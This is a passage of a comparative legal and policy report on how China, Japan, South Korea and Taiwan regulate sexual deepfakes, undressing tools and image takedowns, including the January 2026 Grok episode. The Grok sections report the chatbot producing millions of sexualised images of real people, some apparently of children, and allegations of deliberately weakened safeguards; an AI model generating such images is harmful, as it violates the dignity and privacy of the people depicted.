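The CAC published the case of the Zhejiang company whose app was taken off the app stores as one of ten on 16 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* (2025). Caixin Global reports that the app failed an assessment, whereas 新华社 (2025), Xinhua's Chinese service, lists launching new technology without an assessment among the violations. Xinhua's version fits the rules better because companies may assess their own tools.

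Most enforcement happens through campaigns. On 30 April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase targeted the tools and the second targeted what people do with them (Wininger, 2025, *China Launches Special Campaign*). Undressing tools were among the campaign's named targets. By late June the CAC had removed more than 960,000 items, closed nearly 3,700 accounts and dealt with over 3,500 AI products, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025).

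Those totals are hard to interpret. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported 820,000 removals in Shanghai by 12 June, which would be about 85% of the national figure. It seems more likely that regional offices were counting different things than that Shanghai accounted for so much of the total, even though several large platforms, including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, are based there.

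A second campaign began in spring 2026, this time with the police ministry. By 2 September the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). According to the regulator's notice, some of the accounts had faked pictures of celebrities kissing or dancing suggestively, and some AI agents had obscene cover pictures. Other accounts had posted invented disaster footage or rewritten classic Chinese novels with absurd plots to attract viewers. Companies that refused to correct their faults faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

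None of these totals counts sexual deepfakes separately, and neither does Douyin's figure of 380,000 videos removed in 2025. Douyin compiled that figure itself, as platforms usually do, and has good reason to report a large one because it answers to the CAC. The figure would also rise if people uploaded more such videos and Douyin caught the same share.

The CAC has enforced the labelling rules against bigger companies. In November 2025 it issued warnings and correction orders and had apps removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* (2025). In February 2026 it announced penalties for 13,421 accounts that had posted unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). In April it acted against three products of ByteDance,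 Douyin's owner: the video editor Jianying, the companion app Maoxiang and the image generator Jimeng AI. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) lists summonses, correction orders and warnings among the measures. A missing label is easy to prove, and a company of that size will usually comply, whereas the operators of undressing services never meant to.

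### Open models and private groups

In July 2026, during the second campaign, reporters from the state broadcaster searched Chinese social platforms for undressing tools and found detailed tutorials. Readers asked for the software in the comments, and some posters shared it or invited them into groups. The report, by 央视新闻, also follows a seller whom the provider rules had barely affected.

The man, surnamed Zhang, had started in August 2023, the month the generative AI measures took effect. He adapted a foreign company's open-source image model and sold it with instructions. He ran his groups on an overseas platform, and the largest had 27,000 members. The price rose from about 60 yuan in 2023 to 168 yuan (about US$23) in 2025, and several thousand people paid. Police caught him in June 2025.

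Hardly any of the duties above applied once Zhang's customers had the software. They ran it themselves, so no company checked their identity, reviewed their pictures or kept logs. No Chinese app store listed the product. The 2023 measures did not cover a buyer who used it at home, because he was not offering a service to the public. Caixin Global reports that the safeguards mainly bind large platforms, and that individual developers who use overseas open-source models avoid them.

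On 19 May 2026 a Beijing court sentenced Zhang to 18 months in prison and a fine of 20,000 yuan for illegally using information networks, a crime that carries at most three years. In 2024 another Beijing man, surnamed Bai, received three years for selling nearly 7,000 fake nudes at 1.5 yuan each. Zhang, who had equipped several thousand people to make such pictures, received half that prison term. Selling obscene pictures carries much higher maximum penalties in China than Zhang's offence, but software that produces them is not an obscene picture.

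Bai's case also shows how little a platform may see. He advertised on an overseas social network, where about 30,000 people viewed his posts, then dealt with 351 customers on QQ, a Chinese messaging service. Some asked for pictures of students, teachers or women they worked with. QQ's owner, Tencent, is subject to Chinese law, but a private exchange between two people looks much less like publication than a video on Douyin does.

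Sellers use Telegram because it is beyond the CAC's direct control. After the 2025 campaign, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that undressing and face-swapping software in Chinese was still very easy to get on Telegram. Hidden marks in image files also cannot help people who receive the pictures on paper. In March 2026 a gang in Henan province sent AI-made compromising photographs by registered post to bank employees around the country and demanded money for its silence. Police and postal workers intercepted 280 letters.

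### Censorship and tracking

The Deep Synthesis Provisions also require providers to attend to politics, and a review system that blocks fake nudes can block political satire just as easily. Under Article 4, providers must keep to the "correct political direction", and Article 6 bans harm to the nation's image in the same sentence as harm to other people's rights. The CAC's July 2026 draft revision of the general regulation on internet services would require companies to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party. It also provides for state action against unlawful uses of internet services based outside China, which could include the Telegram groups as well as foreign news sites.

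The CAC had used app removals for political ends before the Provisions existed. In 2020 it ordered the removal of the face-swapping app Reface in China, in a sweep of apps it accused of "disseminating politically harmful content", according to the South China Morning Post's *Censorship sweep punishes deepfake app Reface and online school Xueersi*. During the 2025 campaign, Tencent removed undressing apps and also appears to have removed videos explaining how to reach ChatGPT, which is unavailable in China. The China Media Project took this as evidence that the campaign was partly about ideological security.

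Identity tracking raises a related objection. Hidden marks, logs and verified names could help the police find a man who made a fake nude, but could equally well help them find someone who made a video mocking an official. Article 21 requires providers to give inspectors technical and data support, and the Provisions do not require a court order first. Detection also reduces privacy. In its notice on the 2026 campaign, the regulator praises platforms for enlarging their databases of faces and voiceprints, so a system meant to protect people's biometric data now depends on collecting more of it.

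Defenders of the scheme mostly argue that a state has to act early. Liang points out that there are too many users, and the tools are too easy to use, for victims to stop the abuse or trace it themselves. He therefore wants technology companies to have a duty of oversight at every stage. He accepts that early safety checks are expensive and may limit what a product can do, but thinks they prevent problems that would later become hard to control. 陈兵 (2026), a law professor at Nankai University, defends the digital-human draft in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*. He values the way it divides duties among technical supporters, providers, users and platforms, so that none of them can pass the blame to another. Li Tao, a prosecutor in Zhang's case, told the state broadcaster that nobody could escape liability by pleading that technology is neutral.

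These are good reasons to regulate providers, but they do not answer the objection about censorship. 陈兵 lists manipulation of public opinion among the dangers of virtual humans, alongside fraud and stolen likenesses, and apparently sees no need for separate safeguards. The Provisions also expanded tracking by extending identity checks and logs to the tool itself, and therefore to pictures that a customer may never post. This weakens the possible defense that they changed little because Chinese law has required real names for publishing online since 2017.

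Another country could copy the duties that do most against sexual deepfakes without copying these features. A provider can refuse to generate nudity, and an app store can demand a security assessment, without knowing any customer's name. Identity matters only for finding the maker of an image afterwards, and a law could let police see the logs only with a warrant. The regulator's speed would be harder to copy, because the CAC can have an app removed from the stores without going to court. That power also makes the political uses of the scheme hard to contest.

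## What Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did about Grok

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan allow X, the social network that carries Grok, but none of them had a law designed to make AI companies refuse requests for sexual images of real people. After users began making such images with the chatbot, the three governments had to test in January 2026 how well their existing powers worked against a company based in the United States. China blocks X, so its regulators did not need to negotiate with the company.

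### Three million images in eleven days

On 29 December 2025 X launched a feature that let users ask Grok to alter a photograph with a short written request. Grok posted the result publicly, so users made and distributed an image in one step. Most of the laws described so far treat those as separate acts. xAI owned X, so one group supplied both the tool and the platform.

Two organisations estimated in late January how many sexualised images Grok had made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had made by 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies a total of just over 3 million. The New York Times (2026) counted only images of women, over nine days,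 and estimated 1.8 million, or at least 41% of the posts.

Sampling error hardly affects the larger total, but it matters for the estimate of sexualised images of children. CCDH found 101 such images in its sample and scaled that up to about 23,000. With so few cases, the true number could easily be a fifth higher or lower. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) therefore goes too far in giving 23,000 as a minimum.

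CCDH reached its total of 3 million images without examining the requests, the original photographs or whether anyone had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. The total therefore includes any pictures that people altered of themselves, and perhaps pictures of people who do not exist. CCDH also counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, which may be enough for South Korea's offence but usually not for Taiwan's or for an obscenity charge in Japan. The 3 million images therefore probably include many offences under South Korean law, fewer under Taiwan's and very few under Japan's.

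On 9 January X limited image generation to paying users, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. The company also promised to stop users generating such pictures in places where they are illegal. This restriction would depend on national law, and making a sexual deepfake of an adult for oneself is a crime in South Korea but not in Japan. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on the platform.

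### Japan asks X for a plan

Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect on 1 September 2025, four months before the Grok feature appeared. Its main purpose is to get Japanese companies and researchers to develop and use more AI. A Cabinet Office summary of November 2025 explains that the law was needed because Japan was lagging behind and many people were anxious about the technology. Businesses must cooperate with the government's measures, but the law sets no penalty for those that don't.

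The government's powers over companies come from Article 16, which lets it study how people develop and use AI, analyse cases in which AI has infringed someone's rights, and then give the businesses involved guidance, advice and information. Legislators had sexual deepfakes in mind when they passed the law. On 27 May 2025, the day before the bill became law, Toshiko Takeya of Komeito, a party in the governing coalition, asked whether it contained anything to prevent people using generative AI for child pornography or intimate images. Minister Minoru Kiuchi replied that where existing laws were hard to apply and people's rights were at risk, the government would investigate under Article 16 and then offer guidance and advice. 国会まるごとナビ, an unofficial guide to the Japanese parliament, quotes the exchange.

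The Cabinet Office, which administers the law, soon used the article for its first studies, which covered AI that generates sexual deepfakes and AI used in hiring and staff appraisal. The office concluded that people could already make sexual deepfakes easily and that, judging by the growing number of cases known to victims' organisations, the harm would probably spread. It promised to keep studying the problem with other ministries and to consider countermeasures. The government had still made no new rule when Grok users spread the harm as the office had predicted.

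On 16 January 2026 Japan's government disclosed that the Cabinet Office had asked X to act against the alteration and sexualisation of images and to report its plan. The government might issue guidance under the AI law if nothing improved, according to Bernama's *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026), which carried a Kyodo News report. The minister in charge, Kimi Onoda, said that X had not yet responded and that the government would examine "all possible options, including legal measures", Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) reported. She did not say which legal measures, and guidance was the strongest step available under the AI law itself.

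X's restrictions of 14 January came two days before Tokyo revealed its request, and several other governments had opened investigations by then, so the request is unlikely to have caused the restrictions. It remains unclear what X eventually told the Cabinet Office. In a November 2026 paper on revising the law, the government acknowledged that some businesses had not cooperated with such inquiries under Article 16. It did not name them, so X may or may not be among them.

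One advantage of a request over an order is that officials do not have to show that anyone broke the law. Most of the pictures Grok produced of adults in revealing clothing were probably legal to make in Japan, so a regulator who could act only against illegal content could have done little about them. The Japanese government had used the same approach in 2025, when it asked OpenAI for improvements after people used its video generator Sora to make clips closely resembling Japanese anime. But a company can ignore a request without legal penalty, and its main reason to comply is to protect its business in the country. X has tens of millions of users in Japan, but it risks losing that business only if the government has something to threaten it with.

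### South Korea's regulators

In South Korea, anyone who asked Grok for a sexual deepfake risked up to seven years in prison. Regulators had much less power over X. On 14 January the Korea Media Communications Commission, which supervises broadcasters and online services, told X to submit a plan for preventing illegal or harmful content on Grok and limiting minors' access to it. X had two weeks to reply. If it ignored the demand, the commission could fine it up to 10 million won (US$6,870), according to The Korea Times' *Korea moves to investigate Grok over sexually exploitative deepfake images* (2026).

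An individual who makes a single sexual deepfake in South Korea faces a fine of up to 50 million won, five times what X risked for ignoring its regulator, the Media and Communications Commission. The commission relied on rules for protecting young people online, under which X already had a youth protection officer in Korea and filed annual reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Media and Communications Commission ordered X to establish safety measures* (2026) describes the order as an interim ruling in a continuing investigation. Youth protection rules mainly concern what minors can see, so they are better suited to a 15-year-old who uses Grok than to a 30-year-old woman whose photograph someone else uploads.

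Privacy law fits her case better. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission began a preliminary review in January to decide whether a violation had occurred and whether it had jurisdiction. According to the Korea Times, altering or generating sexual images of identifiable people without their consent may count as unlawful handling of personal data. The possible penalties are also much larger, because the commission can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover for serious breaches. It is difficult, however, to show that xAI, and not only the user who uploaded the photograph, handled the data unlawfully.

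The commission's next public step was international. On 23 February it announced that it had joined a statement by data-protection authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions. The statement asks organisations that develop or use AI to:

- prevent misuse of personal information and the generation of sexual content without consent;
- be open about what their systems may be used for;
- give people an effective way to report images and get them removed quickly;
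- protect children and adolescents with additional measures.

The authorities also agreed to share their experience with such cases. None of this binds a company. Asia Business Daily's *International Data Protection Authorities Join Forces on Grok-Driven Deepfake Concerns* (2026) quotes the commission's chair, Song Kyunghee, on working with other countries, and mentions no formal case against xAI. Authorities have good reason to act together, since no single Asian market matters much to xAI and a change to the model in one place can protect people everywhere. But they issued the statement six weeks after X had changed the feature, and mostly asked for things that xAI had already said it was doing.

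South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January, in the middle of the episode. Unlike the Japanese law, it contains enforceable duties. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label its output, with a clear notice if people could mistake the result for real. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify and reduce risks over the model's life. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, have further duties, and large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. The science ministry can investigate and order a company to correct or stop a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000), and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

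The act would have changed little if it had been in force in December. It does not class image generation as a high-impact field or ban any particular kind of output. Its clearest duty for a service like Grok is to label generated pictures as artificial, but a label leaves the woman in the picture just as exposed. The duty to reduce risks might have helped if officials had read it to include sexual abuse of real people, but it applies only to large models, and smaller ones can also make fake nudes.

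### Taiwan's law of principles

Taiwan is not in the press lists of governments that acted against X that January, which include Britain, Canada, France, India, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines. A Taiwanese ministry may have approached the company privately, but it would have had weaker legal powers than its counterparts in Seoul.

Taiwan's legislature passed an AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, six days before X launched the feature, and it came into force on 14 January 2026. The act sets out seven principles, including privacy, safety and accountability. It instructs the digital ministry to develop a framework for classifying AI risks, and other ministries to write rules for their own fields. For high-risk uses, the government is supposed to settle who is liable and arrange for remedies, compensation or insurance. The act imposes duties on the government, but it contains no fines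 for companies and no power to order a provider to change a model. A ministry would need a new or amended statute before it could require an AI company to refuse to make sexual deepfakes.

Taiwanese officials could still treat X as a platform and, under 2023 rules, fine it if it had no mechanism for removing illegal sexual images. Prosecutors could also pursue users. Grok's design helped them because intent to share is easy to prove when someone requests an image publicly and Grok posts it publicly in reply.

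| Place | Source of power in early 2026 | Most the authorities could do to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, Article 16 | Investigate, guide and advise |
| South Korea | Rules on protecting young people online | Fine of up to 10 million won for ignoring the demand |
| South Korea | Personal Information Protection Act | Fine of up to 3% of turnover, if xAI itself broke the law |
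| South Korea | AI Basic Act, from 22 January | Correction order; fine of up to 30 million won, after a grace period of at least a year |
| Taiwan | AI Basic Act | Nothing directly |
| Taiwan | Platform rules of 2023 | Fine of up to NT$600,000 for having no removal mechanism |

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines went further than Japan, South Korea or Taiwan and moved to block Grok. American states have used general law. In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that it had misled consumers about the safety of its products and had deliberately given Grok weaker safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). The states still have to prove this, but because their claim is about the company's own conduct, they do not need a statute on deepfakes or a list of the users responsible.

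xAI has meanwhile gone after a user. In July 2026 it sued a man who had generated sexualised images of adults and children with Grok, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported. The two lawsuits put opposite answers to the same question before American courts, whether the wrong lay in the request or in the product that carried it out.

### Is supplying an undressing service a crime?

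Japan, South Korea and Taiwan appear to have no separate offence of supplying an undressing service. Unlike Grok, such a service has almost no lawful uses, so its operator ought to be easier to punish, but prosecutors still have to show that he committed an ordinary deepfake offence himself or helped his customers commit one.

The first route works best against a hosted service, where the operator's computer produces the picture and sends it to the customer. In South Korea, the operator of a paid Telegram bot arguably makes the fakes and distributes them for profit, which would bring the three-year minimum sentence. In Taiwan, the intent-to-distribute requirement protects a customer who keeps the picture to himself, but it may not protect the operator, who made the picture intending to send it to the customer. An operator in either country could argue that the customer made the image and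 the software only carried out instructions. In Japan, an operator who sends obscene pictures to anyone who pays could face an obscenity charge, though not if the pictures are pixelated.

Someone who sells software for customers to run at home never handles the pictures, so he can only be an accessory to a customer's crime. His risk therefore depends on how far the law punishes his customers.

| Place | Is a customer who makes a fake of an adult and keeps it committing a crime? | Operator who produces images to order | Seller of software that customers run themselves |
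|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes | Could be charged as maker and distributor | Accessory, if he knew what customers would do |
| Taiwan | Only if he means others to see it | Could be charged with making an image to hand over | Accessory only to customers who meant to share |
| Japan | No | Obscenity, if the images are obscene | Accessory only to customers who break another law, for example by posting the images |

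South Korea's decision to punish people for making sexual deepfakes for private use was aimed at users, but it also means that suppliers can no longer say their customers were doing nothing illegal at home. In Japan, suppliers can still say so, as long as the pictures are of adults.

Japan has an unusually clear precedent on accessory liability in the case of Winny, a free file-sharing program that many people used to copy films and music. Prosecutors charged its developer with aiding copyright infringement. A Kyoto court convicted him in 2006, but an appeal court reversed the conviction, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2011. The judges reasoned that software can have both lawful and unlawful uses, and that developers would be afraid to publish anything if they were liable for every misuse. Under the ruling, a developer is an accessory if he knows that a specific crime is about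 to happen, or if he supplies the program knowing that more than an exceptional share of users will probably use it for crime.

An undressing service would almost certainly fail that test, provided its customers' conduct was criminal. Grok is a less clear case. CCDH estimates that 65% of the images it made in eleven days were sexualised, so such images were hardly exceptional, but few of them were likely to be obscene. A prosecutor would also have to find an individual at the company who knew and accepted what was happening, because the penal codes of all three places mainly punish individuals and apply to companies only where a statute says so.

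Legislators in these countries have outlawed supplying harmful software before. Japan punishes people who create or supply computer viruses, and Taiwan's Criminal Code has an article on programs made specifically for computer crimes. Both laws depend on the program's purpose, which is clear enough for a virus. Image tools are harder to define. A law against any software that can produce a nude would cover a large share of open-weight image models, and one limited to software advertised for undressing people would miss a developer who kept the advertisement vague. The European Union has attempted a definition, and its ban on AI tools for making such images took effect in the first week of December 2026.

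### Blocking the sites

South Korea can also block the sites of suppliers abroad, where its police can't easily arrest anyone. 이데일리's *실제 인물 사진으로 성적 딥페이크까지…AI 음란물 생성 사이트 64건 차단* (2026) reported on 24 August that the authorities had blocked 64 sites for generating AI pornography, including sexual deepfakes made from photographs of real people. The blocks targeted the tools themselves and didn't require a victim, a suspect or a finished picture.

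Blocking only makes a site harder to reach. Four days earlier the government had published an analysis of 34,628 illegal sites that its victim support centre had come across between May 2018 and May 2026. These sites distribute sexual images and most do not generate them, but they are blocked in the same way. Of the 6,683 that were still running, 3,832 opened on an ordinary Korean connection and 2,851 only through a virtual private network, which disguises where the user is. Operators also keep changing their sites' addresses to get around the blocks, according to 아이뉴스24, a South Korean news site. If a site that generates images is blocked, its customers can also switch to software on their own computers.

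The August analysis accompanied a plan to punish the people who run these sites. They now face charges only as accessories to making or distributing the material, so the government is considering a separate offence of opening such a site, modelled on the crime of running a gambling house. Police would also be able to enter a site's computers and delete the originals, as the authorities in Australia and Britain can.

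The comparison with gambling also suits undressing services. A gambling house is illegal because of its purpose, and a prosecutor does not have to tie its owner to each bet. However, the new offence, as described in August, would cover sites that distribute sexual images. It might therefore cover an undressing site that displays its customers' results, but probably not a bot that sends each picture privately to the person who ordered it.

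### Proposals since January

Japan has moved fastest to change its AI law, mostly for reasons unrelated to sexual images. In May 2026, 自由民主党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), a white paper from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, still proposed to move the debate from how strict regulation should be to how to "design trust". But a government working group first met on 28 October, and on 11 November it discussed a draft that would require providers of high-performance AI to take safety measures and report to the government, which could then issue orders backed by penalties. Under the present law, the government can only make inquiries and give guidance and advice, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

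A fuller version followed on 18 November. The government would first recommend improvements, then order them, and a company would face a penalty only if it still refused. Failing to report would also be punishable. Companies would not be punished for developing or using AI, or directly for lacking safeguards. Foreign providers such as xAI would be covered once their services reached a certain level of use in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer that spoke to the working group, had warned that a law that did not cover foreign services would put the whole burden on domestic ones.

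For sexual deepfakes, the draft's list of risks matters most. It covers AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive terrorism, and AI that behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disruption. The draft calls a general law on all AI risks inappropriate and leaves other harms to existing statutes and guidelines, according to 日本時事新聞. The strategy panel's outline of 27 November kept this emphasis. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) describes a duty on advanced AI services to prevent cyberattacks, apparently aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. A Kyodo report relayed by IT之家, a Chinese technology site, gives the examples of refusing questions about hacking or biological weapons and stopping an AI from breaking into other companies' servers. People who merely use AI would face no penalty.

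Under this outline, xAI might be regulated, but the sexual images its users make would not be covered. If something like the Grok episode happened again, the Cabinet Office could again only make requests. Small undressing services would also escape because the draft covers only providers whose AI is powerful enough to play a central part in a major disaster, and it raises the possibility of exempting specialised tools whose design makes them low-risk. The draft sets no numerical threshold, but the European and Californian thresholds that the working group compared are far above the computing needed to train an image model that runs on a home computer.

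The government reasons that specific laws deal better with specific harms, and that a company should not have to satisfy two regulators about one problem. That is sensible where a specific law exists. Japan has one for children, which the Nagoya court has now applied to AI images, but nothing comparable for adults. The minister promised in May 2025 that Article 16 would cover whatever existing laws could not, but in the one large test so far its only result was a letter. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or needs to enforce the rules it has. That question does not yet apply to Japan, which has no rule on this subject to enforce against a provider.

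Civil liability could fill some of the gap. The justice ministry's panel on likeness and voice deals with the rights of the person depicted. A second panel, under the Digital Agency, first met on 24 November 2026 and aims to report as early as June 2027. Its 12 experts will consider whether users, service providers or developers should pay when AI causes damage. The state minister, Akihisa Shiozaki, told them he wanted to avoid "a vacuum of responsibility". The examples in Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026) concern AI agents that buy the wrong thing or fail to cancel a hotel booking. If the panel settles who is liable for an agent's mistakes, its reasoning may not apply to Grok, which did what its users asked. Victims would need a rule that covers harm to other people even when a product works as requested.

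South Korea's media regulator is preparing its own bill. In September 2026 one of its commissioners, Ryu Shin-hwan, presented plans for an AI user protection act that would give people the right to refuse AI services and the right to an explanation, according to 전자신문, a South Korean technology daily. These rights would protect users of AI, who in deepfake cases are the offenders. The government's August plan is more relevant to deepfakes. Its longer-term proposals include a special act that would combine victims' reports, deletion orders, sanctions on companies and preventive supervision. If that supervision covered AI tools, South Korea would have the beginnings of a legal duty on AI providers. The bill on images of fictional people, by contrast, would add to the offences that users can commit without changing the companies' legal position.

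Taiwan's next step depends on how ministries carry out the Basic Act. The digital ministry could classify undressing services as high-risk when it writes its risk framework, but that alone would not penalise anyone. The legislature could go further with a short amendment to the Criminal Code making it an offence to supply such a service, as Article 362 already does for programs written to commit computer crimes.

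## Getting images taken down

An image can keep spreading while police look for a suspect, and convicting the person who shared it doesn't take it offline. Each jurisdiction therefore lets victims request removal without knowing who made the image. South Korea's procedure is the oldest and best documented.

### A request in South Korea

*어느 날 내가 딥페이크 피해자가 됐다* (김민아 and 안희정, 2026) describes a woman who learned from a friend that a sexual picture with her face was circulating in a Telegram room. Someone had made it from ordinary photographs on her social media account. She gave the room's address to the National Center for Digital Sexual Crime Response, a support centre founded by the state. Staff obtained a copy of the picture, put her in touch with the police when she said she wanted to report it, and kept checking whether it reappeared.

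A request usually goes through these stages:

1. The victim saves the web address, a screenshot and any related messages, then applies to the centre online or by phone. If she suspects that an image is circulating but has no address, she can ask the centre to look for it.
2. The centre asks the platform or site to delete the image and continues to search for copies.
3. She or the centre can also go to the content review commission, formerly the Korea Communications Standards Commission, which takes reports around the clock. The commission first asks the site's operator to delete the image.
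4. If the operator does nothing, the case goes to a sub-committee on digital crime, which can issue a formal "correction request".
5. If the image is on a foreign server, the commission tells South Korean internet providers to block access to it, and asks the large foreign platforms to stop it circulating.

The last stage does not remove the original, so people outside South Korea can still open the page, as can anyone inside the country who uses a virtual private network.

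Under South Korea's Telecommunications Business Act, a platform that learns of a sexual deepfake from a report or a victim's request must delete or block it without delay. Regulators can fine a company up to 3% of its related sales if it deliberately fails to do so. The duty covers publicly available material but not private chats. Companies including Naver, Google and Kakao deleted or blocked about 140,000 illegal items in 2025 (장, 2026, *'성 착취물' 등 불법영상 14만여 건 삭제·차단*). That total combines sexual deepfakes with covertly filmed material.

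The centre opened in 2018 and has 46 staff, 23 of whom search for images and file deletion requests. In 2025 it removed 318,000 videos and photographs for 10,600 people, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea's women web sleuths fight AI deepfake porn* (2026). That total includes spycam footage and real intimate images as well as deepfakes. A 33-year-old member of the military told the news agency AFP, which wrote the article, that the centre had also helped pay for a trauma diagnosis she needed as court evidence, and that she could not have got through the legal procedure alone.

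### What the Korean review counts measure

The commission's yearly figures are the longest series on sexual deepfakes in any of the four jurisdictions.

| Period | Cases | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,913 | 159 |
| 2022 | 3,574 | 298 |
| 2023 | 7,187 | 599 |
| 2024 | 23,109 | 1,926 |
| 2025 | 15,808 | 1,317 |
| January to August 2026 | 17,378 | 2,172 |

The 17,378 cases reported for the first eight months of 2026 are almost certainly all those the commission received in that period, rather than a backlog, which would mean that the system had broken down. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) describes them as both "pending review" and "received". But the figures cover fixed periods, and Lee Yeon-hee, the legislator who obtained them, called them the number of reviews. The commission had also issued 19,197 correction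 requests over deepfakes by October, according to 김민아 and 안희정. At the pace of the first eight months, it would have received about 21,700 cases by the end of that month, so it seems to ask for removal or blocking in the great majority of cases.

A case is probably one reported post or web address, so a single picture on forty websites could count as forty cases. The count is therefore a poor measure of the number of victims. It also rises when more people report, as surely happened during the 2024 school scandal, and it misses images in closed chat rooms that nobody reports.

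The monthly average for 2026 is about 65% higher than for 2025, and also higher than for 2024. The newspaper reports a rise of only 9.9% because it compares eight months of 2026 with all of 2025. The numbers had fallen in 2025, the first full year after South Korea extended the offence to makers and viewers.

### Taiwan's 72 hours

Taiwan added platform duties to its *Sexual Assault Crime Prevention Act* in 2023. Article 13 requires a platform to restrict or remove material once it learns of a suspected crime from the authorities, the police or an internet content protection body, and Article 7 extends this to false sexual images. The platform must keep the material and the suspect's data and usage records for 180 days, so that police can still investigate after the page is gone. Under Article 46, officials can fine a company repeatedly until it complies, and can order access restrictions.

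Under the official text of Taiwan's law, companies are fined for failing to remove specific material after a notice. The health ministry's enforcement rules, *性侵害犯罪防治法施行細則*, give them 24 hours for material connected with a sexual assault and 72 hours for secret recordings, leaked intimate images and deepfakes. Focus Taiwan described the fine in 2023 as a penalty for having no mechanism to remove images immediately, which overstates the speed required.

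The 72-hour deadline can start late. A victim applies to the Sexual Image Processing Center, which the ministry opened on 15 August 2023 as a single place to ask for help. The centre notifies the platform and the responsible authority, which is the local government where the victim lives if the company has no registered business in Taiwan. This notice isn't legally binding, so the authority then has to issue a written order, and the 72 hours start only when that order takes effect. An order sent electronically normally takes effect one working day later, so a company that receives one on a Friday could have until the following Thursday.

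If a foreign site gives no contact details and the matter is urgent, officials can block access without serving an order first.

In its first nine and a half months, to the end of May 2024, the centre accepted 1,150 complaints and got material removed in 1,020 of them, about 89%, according to 報新聞's *私密影像被散布怎麼辦？下架管道與刑責一次看* (2026). That is a good result for a new office, but the figure covers only a short period, combines deepfakes with genuine images, and does not show how long removal took or whether copies reappeared.

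A draft amendment of May 2026 would move the two deadlines from the ministry's rules into the statute to give them a stronger legal basis, according to Focus Taiwan's *Statute of limitations for child sex crimes to be extended* (2026). Newtalk reported that when a legislative committee discussed the amendments on 26 August, the legislator Lin Yueh-chin said there were gaps in reporting, removal and psychological support, and asked the ministries to look for unnecessary procedural hurdles.

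*發現私密影像被惡意流傳到網路上，可以怎麼做？* (陳昱捷, 2023), a guide on a Taiwanese legal website, advises victims to save the evidence and go to the police before asking a platform to delete anything, because officers may otherwise find nothing left to investigate. The 180-day rule is supposed to prevent this, but it helps only if the platform obeys it.

### Japan's seven days

Japan's Information Distribution Platform Act, which took effect on 1 April 2025, renamed and expanded a 2001 law that limits the liability of internet providers. The new duties apply to large platforms designated by the communications ministry, which named Google, LINE Yahoo, Meta, TikTok and X as the first five that April. Each must offer a clear way to request removal, employ specialists to examine requests, publish its removal standards and report on its decisions every year.

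A person who believes that a post infringes their own rights can apply to have it removed. The platform then has to investigate and tell the applicant within seven days whether it will remove the post, with reasons if it refuses. The statute allowed the ministry to set this limit as high as 14 days. The platform can take longer if it needs to consult the poster and tells the applicant so.

The platform must answer within seven days, but these duties don't oblige it to remove the image. If it refuses, the victim has to go to court. The state can penalise a platform that ignores the procedure. It starts with a recommendation, followed by an order, and a company that defies the order risks a fine of up to 100 million yen (about US$640,000). The state can't use this power to penalise a platform that answers promptly but wrongly.

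The seven-day deadline applies only if the victim or someone acting for her makes the request. A teacher who finds a fake of a pupil can report it, but that report doesn't start the deadline. The South Korean commission and the Taiwanese centre both accept reports from other people, which matters because many victims don't know that the images exist.

Japan has a faster removal rule for genuine intimate images. Under the 2001 law, a provider that is unsure about a post can ask the poster for his views, and if he doesn't object within seven days, it can delete the post without owing him damages. The 2014 act against revenge porn cuts that period to two days. Since that act doesn't cover deepfakes, a platform dealing with one probably has to wait the full week to be sure of this protection.

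Website blocking is rare in Japan. Internet providers have voluntarily blocked child pornography since 2011, but the law strictly protects the secrecy of communications, so inspecting customers' traffic to block other sites could be illegal. Foreign sites showing fakes of adult women remain accessible to Japanese users.

### China's notice procedure

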